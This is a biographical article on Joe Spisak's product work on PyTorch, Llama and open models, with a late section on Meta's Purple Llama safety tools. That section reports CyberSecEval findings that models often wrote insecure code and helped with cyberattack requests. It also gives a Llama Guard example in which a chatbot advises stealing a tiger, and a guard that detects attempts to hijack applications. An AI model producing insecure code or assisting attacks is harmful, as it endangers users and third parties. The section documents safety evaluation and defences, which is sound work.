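# Joe Spisak: A Career in AI Product Management, from PyTorch to Llama and Reflection AI

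## From Intel and Amazon to product lead for PyTorch

Joe (Joseph) Spisak is a technology executive who has spent much of his career on the tools that other people use to build artificial intelligence. At Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, he led product work for PyTorch, the software that a large share of AI researchers use to write their models. He later did the same for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models, and by June 2026 he was a vice president at the startup Reflection AI. He didn't invent PyTorch or Llama, but he spoke publicly for both, and they are two of the most widely used open projects in AI.

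A *model* here is a neural network, a program that turns an input such as a photo or a sentence into an output such as a label or a reply. Training sets its behaviour by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A *framework* is the software library engineers use to describe, train and run a network. PyTorch is a framework and Llama is a family of models. A *product lead* decides what a technical team builds, for whom, and on what terms it is released. Product leads usually spend a lot of time talking to partners and users, and write little core code.

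Most public information about Spisak comes from speaker biographies and his employers' own pages, which are reliable enough for job titles but rather less reliable on who deserves credit.

### Chips, then Amazon

O’Reilly's *Joseph Spisak* (2018), a speaker page for an AI conference, lists Spisak's education as a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Michigan State University, an MBA and a master's in finance from the University of Denver, and a programme in entrepreneurship and innovation at Stanford's business school.

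Spisak spent about a decade in semiconductors, working in design, strategy and product management, according to Product School's *Joe Spisak*. At Intel he was director of machine learning segment strategy, according to MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*. Such jobs involve deciding which machine-learning customers a chipmaker should design for and sell to. The dates of the Intel post are not public. He also worked at Motorola and had spent more than 17 years in technology, according to an author's note he supplied to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

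By spring 2017 he was leading product management for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) at Amazon. The job covered tools and partnerships, and he wrote about both on AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog. The tools included the Deep Learning AMI, a disk image that let customers start a cloud machine with popular frameworks already installed. His posts on partnerships described joint work with the chipmaker Nvidia, including a plan to train more than 100,000 developers. He also announced a program under which AWS vetted and endorsed outside machine-learning vendors, starting with 17. Another announcement covered a two-year research partnership with Caltech that paid for graduate fellowships and cloud computing.

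In spring 2017 Spisak wrote one of these AWS posts with Yangqing Jia, a research lead at Facebook, about Caffe2, a framework that Jia had designed and Facebook had just released. They grouped frameworks by who used them. Researchers tended towards Theano, Torch "and most recently PyTorch", while industry ran Caffe, TensorFlow or Apache MXNet. PyTorch was missing from the post's list of frameworks on Amazon's disk image. Spisak's later job at Facebook was largely to remove this division between research and industry frameworks.

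Spisak was still at Amazon after AWS launched the vendor scheme in late 2017. The earliest firm date for him at Facebook is 7 September 2018, when he spoke at the O'Reilly conference as the company's product manager for PyTorch, so he moved at some point in between. This is consistent with what he told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, a podcast interview, in July 2024, that he had been at Meta for close to "six or seven years". Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025), a profile on the company's careers site, describes Spisak and the engineer Natalia Gimelshein as part of the PyTorch journey "since the very beginning". That can't be literally true of Spisak, because the work started in 2016 (Facebook, 2021) and the first public release followed in early 2017, when he was at Amazon.

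The profile is fair on a looser reading. According to the same page, Gimelshein joined Meta to work on PyTorch 2.0, so someone can evidently be part of the journey without having been on the staff in 2016. PyTorch 1.0, which Facebook meant for products as well as research, dates from 2018. Soumith Chintala, the engineer who co-created PyTorch and led it for most of its life, also places Spisak early in the project. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) thanked Spisak as one of the people who "made the launch happen", ahead of a longer list of people who became important later, though he didn't say which launch he meant.

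### Two frameworks in one company

PyTorch's problem in 2018 was that Facebook used it for research but not in its products. Chintala said in O'Reilly's *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch* that this was deliberate company policy, with PyTorch for research and Caffe2 for production. He added that, as the team had expected, product builders outside the company had not adopted PyTorch at all, because its models were hard to ship to phones.

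The split had a technical cause. PyTorch runs each line of code immediately, recording the operations as it goes, then works backwards through that record to calculate how to adjust the weights. A researcher can therefore stop anywhere to inspect the numbers, and can build networks whose shape changes from one input to the next. Caffe2 needed the whole computation in advance, as a fixed graph of operations. This made experimenting less convenient, but it allowed software to rearrange the graph and fit it to a particular chip before running anything.

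Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production*, from May 2018, sets out how a model got from one side to the other:

1. A researcher wrote the network in PyTorch, trained it, and revised it until it worked.
2. Engineers translated either the training script or the trained model into a Caffe2 graph. At first they did this by hand, which was slow and introduced errors.
3. Caffe2 optimised the graph, for example by reusing memory and by calling the chip's own fast routines.
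4. The result went out to Facebook's servers or into its phone apps.

The production side was too big to neglect, because Caffe2 was then running on more than a billion phones and making over 200 trillion predictions a day.

Facebook first tried to fix the second step. In 2017, it and other companies released ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for describing neural networks. PyTorch could export a model as an ONNX file and Caffe2 could import it, so nobody had to retype the network. Other companies' tools could read the format too, and Facebook's *AI at F8 2018* (2018) listed Google's TensorFlow, Amazon's MXNet and Baidu's PaddlePaddle among those ONNX supported. Spisak was product manager for both ONNX and PyTorch. Even with ONNX, Facebook still had to maintain both PyTorch and Caffe2, and the company conceded that manual steps remained.

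TorchScript was the more ambitious remedy, in which PyTorch produced the graph itself. Tracing runs the model once on a sample input and records the operations that occur. Scripting compiles the source code directly, which preserves loops and branches that a single run might miss. Either way, the output can run from C++, without Python on the server or phone. A researcher could continue working in the immediate style and convert the model at the end, keeping most of the code.

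Scripting could handle only part of Python, and Chintala (2022), in *Decisions and Pivots*, called the result "a rough ride" because Python is large and people like to use most of it. He also thought the team had given users too little reason to use scripting, because it had focused on exporting models for production when it might have made converted models dramatically faster. By 2022, the team was taking TorchScript apart.

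Facebook went beyond conversion and merged the two projects' code and staff. Its public reason, described above, was that turning an idea into a product still took three tools and some manual work. Chintala gives a more candid reason, that PyTorch was "very underfunded" and critics dismissed it as a toy. One of its creators and three undergraduate friends had written the first version of its distributed-training code as a class project. Merging with Caffe2 brought a much larger team and growing funding, but it also meant that only Facebook engineers could commit changes to the code, which made contributing harder for outsiders for some years. Combining the teams took from 2018 to 2020, and Chintala describes the difficulty as more social than technical. During that time, the rival compilers XLA and TVM pulled ahead.

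"I made the call," Chintala writes of the merger. Facebook announced it in May 2018, and it is unclear whether Spisak had joined the company by then. So an engineer made the decision that turned PyTorch into a production framework, and Spisak's role was to build on it.

### What the product work consisted of

*Facebook Accelerates AI Development with New Partners for PyTorch 1.0* (Spisak, 2018), posted on 2 October 2018, the day of the first PyTorch Developer Conference, is Spisak's own first major statement on the subject. It describes the same problem from the user's side. People had to prototype in one tool and deploy in another that was often incompatible, so research reached products late. Most of the post is about other companies.

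Amazon, his previous employer, was offering ready-configured PyTorch 1.0 on SageMaker, its service for training and running models. Microsoft was adding support across its Azure cloud. Google, whose own TensorFlow competed with PyTorch, offered its cloud customers a PyTorch disk image, and its engineers were working with Facebook's to make PyTorch run on Google's custom AI chips. Arm, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm were tuning their own software for it. The online school Udacity was launching a free PyTorch course, with Facebook paying for 300 of the students to continue, and fast.ai was releasing a teaching-friendly library built on PyTorch 1.0.

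This work was similar to his job at Amazon, where he had made other people's frameworks run well on one company's cloud, except that he now wanted one framework to run on everybody's cloud and chips. In Meta's 2025 profile, he recalls that the aim was to get PyTorch "into every place possible", from data centres to mobile devices. He explains that developers need to deploy models on whatever hardware is available, so the project had to offer choices.

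Partnerships of this sort depend on engineering that a product manager doesn't do. Chintala credits a long clean-up of PyTorch's internals, which he calls a "bubble-gum wrapped house of cards", for outside chip support and for getting the work with Google properly started. Spisak also wasn't the only person doing product work. Chintala lists "being the PM" (product manager) among his own jobs over the years, and when Facebook publicised its internal switch to PyTorch in 2021, it quoted Aparna Lakshmi Ratan, a product director. Spisak was probably the main outward-facing product person on a project that engineers led.

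In September 2018, Spisak gave a talk on how PyTorch 1.0 would shorten the path from research to production. On 11 September 2019, he and Hao Lu, a Facebook research scientist who specialised in AI compilers, presented *Scaling AI experiences at Facebook with PyTorch*, an O'Reilly session on using PyTorch at large scale in vision, language and translation. In November 2020, he and his colleague Francisco Massa taught a beginners' class at Splash, a weekend of classes that MIT students run for high-schoolers. The class used free online notebooks, so students didn't need to install anything.

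Facebook took years to switch its own AI systems from Caffe2 to PyTorch. In June 2021 it announced that it was moving all of them, over a year after starting to do so. By then it had more than 1,700 PyTorch models in full production, and 93 percent of its new training models for identifying and analysing content used the framework. Engineers could take a few weeks to check that a model behaved the same in both frameworks. For one family of models, which pick out people in video for augmented-reality effects, the switch cut deployment time from up to three days to minutes.

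### The "lingua franca" argument

Why should a company spend so much effort on a tool that it gives away? Spisak's answer, in the Sequoia Capital interview, is that PyTorch was a "lingua franca", a common language between Facebook and an outside world that was inventing things faster than any one company could. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Researchers everywhere are producing new network designs, most of which Facebook will not think of first.
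- If those researchers write in PyTorch, their published code and trained models arrive in a form that Facebook already runs.
- Facebook can then test a new design in-house almost at once, and adopt it if it beats what the company has.
- Researchers will only choose the tool in large numbers if it is open.

His example is content integrity, Facebook's name for finding posts that break its rules. The company published data sets, including one of hateful memes, and outsiders competed to build better models. Spisak recalls improvements "week over week, month over month", and says Facebook could easily adopt them because they used the same framework as Facebook.

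The mechanism is plausible, and there is evidence for part of it. In 2021 Facebook reported that over 85 percent of its user-facing integrity models that combine text and images ran on PyTorch and an in-house library built on it. One of these models judged a whole post at once, since a picture and a caption can each be harmless alone but hateful together. However, Facebook was mostly describing its own engineers' work. It gave no example of adopting and deploying an outside design, and Spisak's recollection is the only source for that step.

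The argument also depends on two conditions holding at once. First, the company's products must run on the common tool, which wasn't the case at Facebook until the Caffe2 migration was well along. While Caffe2 ran production, PyTorch models from outside the company had to be translated, just as internal ones did. Second, outsiders must prefer the tool. This was largely true before Spisak's product work began, since by May 2018 PyTorch was already the second-most cited framework in recent AI preprints. Chintala thinks PyTorch succeeded with researchers mainly because of the original product and the team's care not to break old code, and that the production push did little for researchers. If he is right, the merger and the partnerships established the first condition rather than the second, and also brought in many companies.

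Everyone else who uses PyTorch gets the same benefit, including Facebook's competitors. Spisak answers this objection by pointing to Meta's business model. Meta has never sold cloud computing or built a paid PyTorch service, and it makes its money from products that improve when the research does. On that view, a rival's gain does Meta little harm. The argument is weaker for a company that sells the technology itself.

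By 2025 he was also using "lingua franca" in a narrower sense, and in Meta's profile it describes PyTorch's role between the company's own research and product teams. This is the same problem as in 2018, but the profile discusses it in the past tense.

Meta reported in August 2025 that 63 percent of training models and 70 percent of AI research implementations used PyTorch, and that it ran more than 5 trillion inferences (single uses of a trained model) a day across 50 data centres. The profile gives no method or outside source for these figures. Three months later, Chintala wrote of "90%+ adoption in AI", also without a method. The inference count is especially hard to interpret because Facebook had claimed 200 trillion daily predictions for Caffe2 in 2018, and the two totals can't be counts of the same thing. There is little doubt that PyTorch became the leading framework, but none of these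 percentages is independent evidence of how far it leads.

### The foundation, the science teams and Google

In September 2022, Mark Zuckerberg announced that PyTorch would move from Meta's sole control to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) listed AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as the founding board companies. All but AMD had appeared in Spisak's 2018 partner post. The move lowered the risk for companies building on PyTorch that Meta would steer the project to suit itself.

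Spisak took Meta's seat on the board and still held it in 2025. The seat carries limited technical power. Under its charter (PyTorch Foundation, 2025), the foundation raises and spends money for the projects with the board's guidance, while a separate technical council handles coordination. The people who maintain the code kept control over features and releases, as Meta's *PyTorch Foundation* had promised at the start. Accounts of who brought about the move overlap, though they may not conflict. Spisak's biography in PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* credits "he and the team" with taking PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, and Chintala lists the handover to industry among his own jobs.

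Around this time Spisak also led AI for Science in FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, where PyTorch had begun. The work included protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its sequence) and AI for mathematics. A Product School biography that describes this job calls his PyTorch post a previous one. It uses the name Meta, so it dates from late 2021 or after. He later said he had helped lead PyTorch for five years, which doesn't quite fit with the biography, so he may have done both jobs for a while.

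Several of these teams left to start companies. Spisak's board biography lists EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, as "former FB" among the startups he advises as an investor. The mathematics group, which he calls one of his old teams, included founders of the French AI company Mistral. He also speaks warmly of Galactica, a FAIR language model trained on scientific papers. He credits others with leading it, but thinks it was ahead of its time despite "a lot of bad press". There is no record of what Spisak himself decided in these projects.

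Neither the title nor the dates of Spisak's job at Google are public. His 2024 PyTorch Conference biography says he led product teams at "Meta/Facebook, Google and Amazon", and SXSW London's *Joe Spisak*, from 2026, also includes Google. The biographies from 2018, 2020 and his science period don't mention it. The most likely time for the job is a short period just before July 2023, the start date The Org's *Joseph Spisak* gives for his post as a director of product management at Meta. That is a guess based on gaps in the record, and the earlier biographies may simply have left Google out, as most of them leave out Motorola.

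## Directing product for Llama and arguing for open models

From about July 2023, Spisak was a director of product management in Meta's generative AI organisation (generative AI models write text or make images). He worked on Llama, with the outside companies that hosted it or built on it, and on open-source AI more generally. By 2024 he was "Product Director and Head of Open Source" there, according to his biography for The AI Conference.

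Sequoia Capital's introduction to Spisak's July 2024 interview says that he "leads the team behind Llama", which gives him too much credit. He told Sequoia that Llama "took a village", and other people had overlapping or more senior product jobs. The Org's *Ragavan Srinivasan* lists Srinivasan as Meta's vice president of product from November 2023, and The Org's *Arun Rao* describes Rao as the lead product manager developing Llama models. Postman's *Rangaprabhu Parthasarathy*, a conference biography, says that Parthasarathy, another product director, worked on Llama 3.2 and shipped two of the Llama 4 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the third generation, names Spisak, Srinivasan and Rao as core contributors, meaning that they worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its run, but it doesn't specify their individual roles.

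Part of Spisak's job was promoting Llama in public. In October 2023 he spoke about companies adopting it, in Meta's session *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023). At The AI Conference in 2024 he gave a talk called "Llama, Open intelligence for all". According to its abstract, Llama had been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, though the number of users may be lower because one developer can download the same model many times. On 17 April 2025 he explained to the AI User Conference how large AI systems fit together, from chips to agents, using PyTorch and Llama as examples. The abstract of an undated AI Council talk, *Innovating with Open Generative AI*, also names Spisak, but the listed speaker is his colleague Amit Sangani, so it's unclear who gave it.

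Most of what follows about his views comes from the Sequoia interview, which he gave two days after Meta released its largest Llama model. Sequoia is a venture-capital firm, and free models cut costs for the kind of startup it funds. The hosts called the release an "incredible gift to the ecosystem". They asked what Meta gained and what the case against open models was, but rarely pressed him on the answers. The Org lists Spisak as a limited partner at Sequoia, which would mean he had money in its funds. No other source confirms this, and the profile dates from after the interview.

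### From a side project to 405 billion weights

Spisak traces Llama 1 to FAIR's mathematics group, which included Mistral's future founders. He says they published their research during the day and were "grabbing compute" at night to train a language model, but he is the only source for the night work. According to the Llama 3 paper, Meta trained the first two generations on its research cluster and moved to its production clusters only for the third, which is consistent with a project that began in research.

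Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, and notes that FAIR shipped it despite a "Mistral exodus". Llama 3 followed in April 2024 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). Spisak called these the "appetizer". The 8B beat Llama 2 70B by so much that he wondered whether the chart was right. Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024, updated both models and added one with 405 billion weights (405B).

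He told Sequoia that Meta had trained the 405B on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 16,000 GPUs. The paper gives 15.6 trillion tokens and up to 16,000 GPUs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the 405B needed about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. The paper gives the same total, which is almost 50 times what the largest Llama 2 needed. To choose the model's size, Meta trained many small models, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it to the full compute budget, which gave 402 billion weights.

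Spisak thought the advance came mostly from this scale. He said the team hadn't taken on much research risk, and he compared the work to GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose main novelty was also its size. The paper largely supports this view. Meta chose a standard network design over a newer one, in which only part of the network runs for each token, to keep training stable. But the paper also credits better and more varied data, so scale alone leaves out the work of cleaning and filtering. The engineering was also hard. In one stretch, faulty GPUs interrupted the training run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72.

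The 405B model performed close to the best closed models. The paper reports that it scored 87.3 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 89.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a harder science test, it scored 51.1 percent against Claude's 59.4.

### The licence and the "open source" label

Meta also changed the licence for Llama 3.1. Fortune (2023) reported that users could not use Llama 2 to improve any other large language model, and Llama 3 kept that ban. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta deleted the ban for 3.1.

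Spisak says that the decision took many meetings with Zuckerberg. Users of closed models had long complained that they couldn't train on the outputs, though some did so "slightly unscrupulously". Academics wanted the release too, and Spisak recalls Percy Liang of Stanford texting him all the time to ask when it would come. Meta wanted "maximal adoption", which the ban hindered.

The main use that it had blocked was distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. A developer who wants a cheap model for, say, answering insurance questions could do it like this:

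1. Collect several thousand realistic questions.
2. Have the 405B answer them.
3. Throw out the bad answers, by hand or with another model.
4. Fine-tune a small model on the questions and answers that remain.

The old licence allowed step 4 only if the small model was itself a Llama 3 or derived from one. The new licence allowed it for any developer's model. A developer who holds the 405B's weights can also record the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which teaches the small model more than the chosen token alone. The small model is then cheaper to run, because an 8B model does roughly a fiftieth of the 405B's arithmetic per token.

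Meta had already used its 405B model to improve its own 8B and 70B models during the later stages of training. Spisak called the larger model a "massive teacher" and said Nvidia and AWS were building distillation recipes for customers.

The new licence still has conditions. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and they lose the licence if they sue claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

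Spisak calls Llama "open source" throughout the interview. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, says it isn't. Its definition forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of use. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative described Llama 2 as available only "to some users under some conditions". A year later, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it found the same faults in the 3.x licences and objected that newer versions also exclude people in the European Union.

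The critics are right about the definition. In practice, the limit of 700 million users affects only a few giant companies, and a startup that passes it after a version's release can keep using that version. But the use policy affects everybody, and Meta can change the terms with each release. The missing training data is a separate problem, and it isn't unusual among open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Initiative's definition requires.

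### Giving the weights away costs Meta little

When asked why Meta would give away something so expensive, Spisak gave the same answer he had given about PyTorch, that Meta makes its money from other products. Zuckerberg made the same argument in 2024, saying releasing Llama doesn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would undercut that of a company selling access to its models.

The usual objection to open models, as Fortune (2025) put it, is that rivals can copy, fine-tune or commoditise what a company gives away. Spisak said that Meta had discussed this and that he wasn't too worried because the team was moving so fast, having gone from Llama 1 to Llama 3.1 in about 17 months. That answer holds only while Meta keeps up the pace, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, was "widely panned as a dud" according to Fortune (2026). The licence also suggests that Meta was more worried than he indicated,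 since the 700-million-user clause keeps its largest competitors from using Llama freely.

Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence while rivals captured more revenue by selling access to their models. Spisak was right that Meta had no such sales to lose in 2024, but by releasing Llama openly, Meta also gave up the chance to build that business.

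His comments on Mistral show how much the argument for open models depends on Meta's position. Mistral was trying to make money from its open models, but hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks would offer the same models, sometimes at a lower price. He thought this was why Mistral had put a research-only licence on a recent model.

### Outside use improves Meta's products

Spisak extended his "lingua franca" argument from PyTorch to Llama, saying that Meta would again benefit from what outsiders build and the faults they find. He added the example of French, which a model supports properly only if it handles the French of France, Canada and Cameroon. He argued that people in those places can adapt a model better than a team in California can. Meta also responded to requests from developers by giving Llama 3.1 a longer context, which let the model take in more text at once.

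The analogy with PyTorch is weaker than Spisak made it sound. When an outsider published a new design in PyTorch, Facebook could run the code. An outsider who fine-tunes Llama for Cameroonian French owns the result under the licence and needn't publish it or show it to Meta. Even a published version is a modified copy of one generation of Llama, and Meta can't simply merge it into the next because it trains each generation from scratch. Meta can still learn from the data or the method if the outsider shares them. Spisak gave no example of an outside adaptation of Llama that ended up in a Meta product.

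Publishing a model's weights also helps a small developer reach customers it can't serve itself. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines. Meta had less need of this benefit because it already had billions of users and its own data centres.

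### Models are becoming a commodity

Spisak told Sequoia, "I do think models are commoditizing. I think the value is elsewhere." He reasoned that anyone with enough data and computing power could roughly match the state of the art without other advantages. He also pointed to GPT-4o mini, a strong small model that OpenAI had just priced at 15 cents per million input tokens. For Meta, the value was in its assistant and in Instagram and WhatsApp.

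He was right about prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For a score that models have only just reached, it falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to under 5-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition soon removes the premium companies can charge for a new ability.

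So any fixed level of ability does turn into something like a commodity, and quickly. The best available level keeps moving, however, and closed companies still hold it. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, counting back from each open release to the first public closed model that had scored as well:

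| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind the frontier, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. On this measure, the 405B was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as any of its successors. Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. The two results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, while closed labs go on releasing better ones.

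A few months' lead has turned out to be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Spisak's view that the value lies outside the models. Some of that money may be paying for the coding tools built around the models, which would fit his view better. Closed companies also cut their own prices for older abilities, and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this makes open models less of a threat than they appear. Open models still had a price advantage in September 2026, when Mozilla put the best one three points behind the leading closed model at 60 percent of the price.

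### Startups should build on open weights

Spisak advised founders against pre-training, the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. He wouldn't say what Llama 3 had cost, only that it was "very expensive" and that Llama 4 would cost more. He said startups should take an open model and focus on their own data and users. He admitted that this takes staff who can fine-tune and run models, skills that a company needs less if it rents a finished service.

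In return, the startup gets control, and his example was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. Many of those in Llama 3 8B are 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers each. LoRA leaves such a matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Their product is a full-sized matrix of corrections, which the software adds to the original. The 16 is the *rank*, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections. The two thin matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original. Adapting two of the full-sized matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at 16 bits each.

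That small file contains everything the model learned from the customer's data. Spisak complained that many fine-tuning services don't hand it over, so the customer must keep paying to run the model there and is "held hostage". Getting the file from a closed provider wouldn't help much, since the corrections are useless without the original matrices. With Llama, a customer who has the file can download the original matrices and take both to another host.

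Owning the weights is of limited use to someone who can't run them. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes. The servers Meta used to train the model each have eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece, or 640 in all, so the 405B doesn't fit on one server, even before counting the memory it needs for users' text. Storing each weight in 8 bits reduces the total to 405 gigabytes but may reduce accuracy. The 8B needs only 16 gigabytes and fits on a single GPU. Most startups could therefore control a small Llama completely, but for the 405B they would probably rent machines and be free to switch providers.

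His advice against pre-training has remained reasonably sound for companies whose product is an application, but it depends on others continuing to train and release good open models. Spisak later joined Reflection AI, a startup that builds its own open models.

### Open and closed models can coexist

He expected open and closed models to coexist. He compared them to Linux, the free operating system, and Windows, which have shared the market for decades because people need different things. He didn't want AI to become "completely closed", but he was happy for closed companies to do well, and his 2024 conference biography lists Anthropic among the companies he backed or advised.

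So far he has been right, as both kinds were thriving in late 2026. But Linux is a doubtful basis for predicting how long this will last. Thousands of contributors can each improve a piece of Linux, and it would survive losing almost any one of them. A model like the 405B needs a single organisation to pay for an enormous training run, and then another for the next generation. When Sequoia's hosts asked whether Meta would always release Llama openly, Spisak wouldn't rule out a change, though he said Zuckerberg was "really committed". Within two years, Meta was keeping some of its best models closed.

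## His case for open safety tools

Spisak also argued that openness makes models safer. He told Sequoia that Meta wanted outsiders to attack Llama so it could fix the problems they found. Meta published free software for screening a model's inputs and outputs, and Spisak promoted it in his talks. An AI Council abstract offered a lesson in using "Purple Llama components to build responsibly", and The AI Conference's *Llama, Open intelligence for all* (2024) listed "system level safety components" among his topics.

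### What Meta released

Purple Llama is Meta's umbrella project for open safety tools. In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, and purple stands for doing both. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (7 December 2023) introduced Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for models that write code. They were accompanied by a Responsible Use Guide, which Meta had first published with Llama 2 that summer. In the guide, Meta told developers to check every input and output. New America's *Responsible Use* said that the guide placed "a huge amount of trust" in those developers, and that even well-meaning ones might struggle. The new tools made some of the guide's advice easier to follow.

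*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests. A scanner with 189 rules searches public code for insecure lines. A model then receives either the ten lines before such a flaw or a request to write code for the same job, and the scanner checks whether its code contains a similar mistake. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI wrote insecure code 30 percent of the time. They also complied with about half of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and models that were better at coding did worse on both tests. Hand checks showed that the scanner missed 21 percent of insecure answers but was rarely wrong when it flagged one, so the true rate of insecure code was probably somewhat above 30 percent.

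Meta expanded the project in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) announced Llama Guard 3, which covers eight languages, and Prompt Guard, a small model designed to detect attempts to hijack an application. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) extended the tests to phishing and to attacks a model carries out by itself. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, calls the CyberSecEval family the longest-running of its kind.

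In April 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, which can also judge images; LlamaFirewall, which runs several guards together; and Prompt Guard 2. That month it also started a programme to help selected partners use AI in their cyber-defence. By 2026 it presented the collection as *Llama Protections*. In August 2026 Meta still offered Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 in its developer documentation, though both were over a year old.

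### Who led the work

"We released Purple Llama last December," Spisak told Sequoia, speaking for Meta. A Meta careers profile says that another product director, "Vincent G." (almost certainly Vincent Gonguet), led the company's AI trust and safety team. It lists "Joe S." separately as a product director in generative AI. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) thanks Gonguet and Spisak, among ten people, for "product, technical and organization support".

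Spisak is not one of that paper's eleven authors, and the first CyberSecEval paper does not name him as an author or in its acknowledgements. Other Meta employees presented the later tools to developers in 2025. Spisak helped with Llama Guard and publicised the project, but there is no sign that he designed any of the tools.

### One request, step by step

Inan and colleagues illustrate Llama Guard with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. In a chatbot that uses the guard, the request goes through these steps:

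1. The chatbot's software sends the question to Llama Guard, with a numbered list of harms (such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning) and an instruction to judge the user's message.
2. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the number of the harm. This question is safe. If it weren't, the software could refuse at this point.
3. The main model writes a reply. In the example it tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.
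4. The software sends the conversation to Llama Guard again, now with an instruction to judge the reply. The guard labels it unsafe, under criminal planning.
5. The software withholds the reply and shows a standard refusal.

The second check matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. Developers can also rewrite the list of harms. During training, Meta randomly removed categories from the list. When it removed all the categories an example violated, it changed that example's label to "safe". This taught the guard to apply the list it was given.

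Spisak said a company can update the safety parts separately, which he called "much easier" than changing the core model. In the tiger example, the developer can swap in a better guard without changing the main model. Meta has since done this with Prompt Guard. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the new version can directly replace the old one and works with both Llama 3 and Llama 4.

He also thought that guard models could be much smaller. Meta's internal guards ran on an 8B model, which he called "kind of expensive" for a secondary model, and a guard only has to pick a label, while a chatbot has to write paragraphs. How much a smaller guard saves depends on the main model. An 8B guard adds very little to the computation of the 405B, but it at least doubles that of an 8B chatbot, because it processes the prompt once alone and again with the reply.

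Meta later published smaller guards, including a Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million weights, and Meta says the smaller one cuts delay and computing costs by up to 75 percent while catching slightly fewer attacks. But the main guard grew, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4 at 12 billion weights, 50 percent more than the model Spisak had found expensive. Llama Guard 4 handles images as well as text, so his point holds better for narrow tasks than for a general-purpose guard.

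### How often the guards are wrong

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model's technical summary, reports results on Meta's internal tests. People or software had already labelled each example, and the guard had to match the label:

| What Llama Guard 3 judged | Harmful items it caught | Harmless items it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in English | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Replies in English | 93.1% | 4.0% |
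| Replies in other languages | 80.5% | 3.3% |
| Replies when the model used tools | 88.4% | 17.6% |

On the same test, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of harmless English replies, compared with 15.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training for the task.

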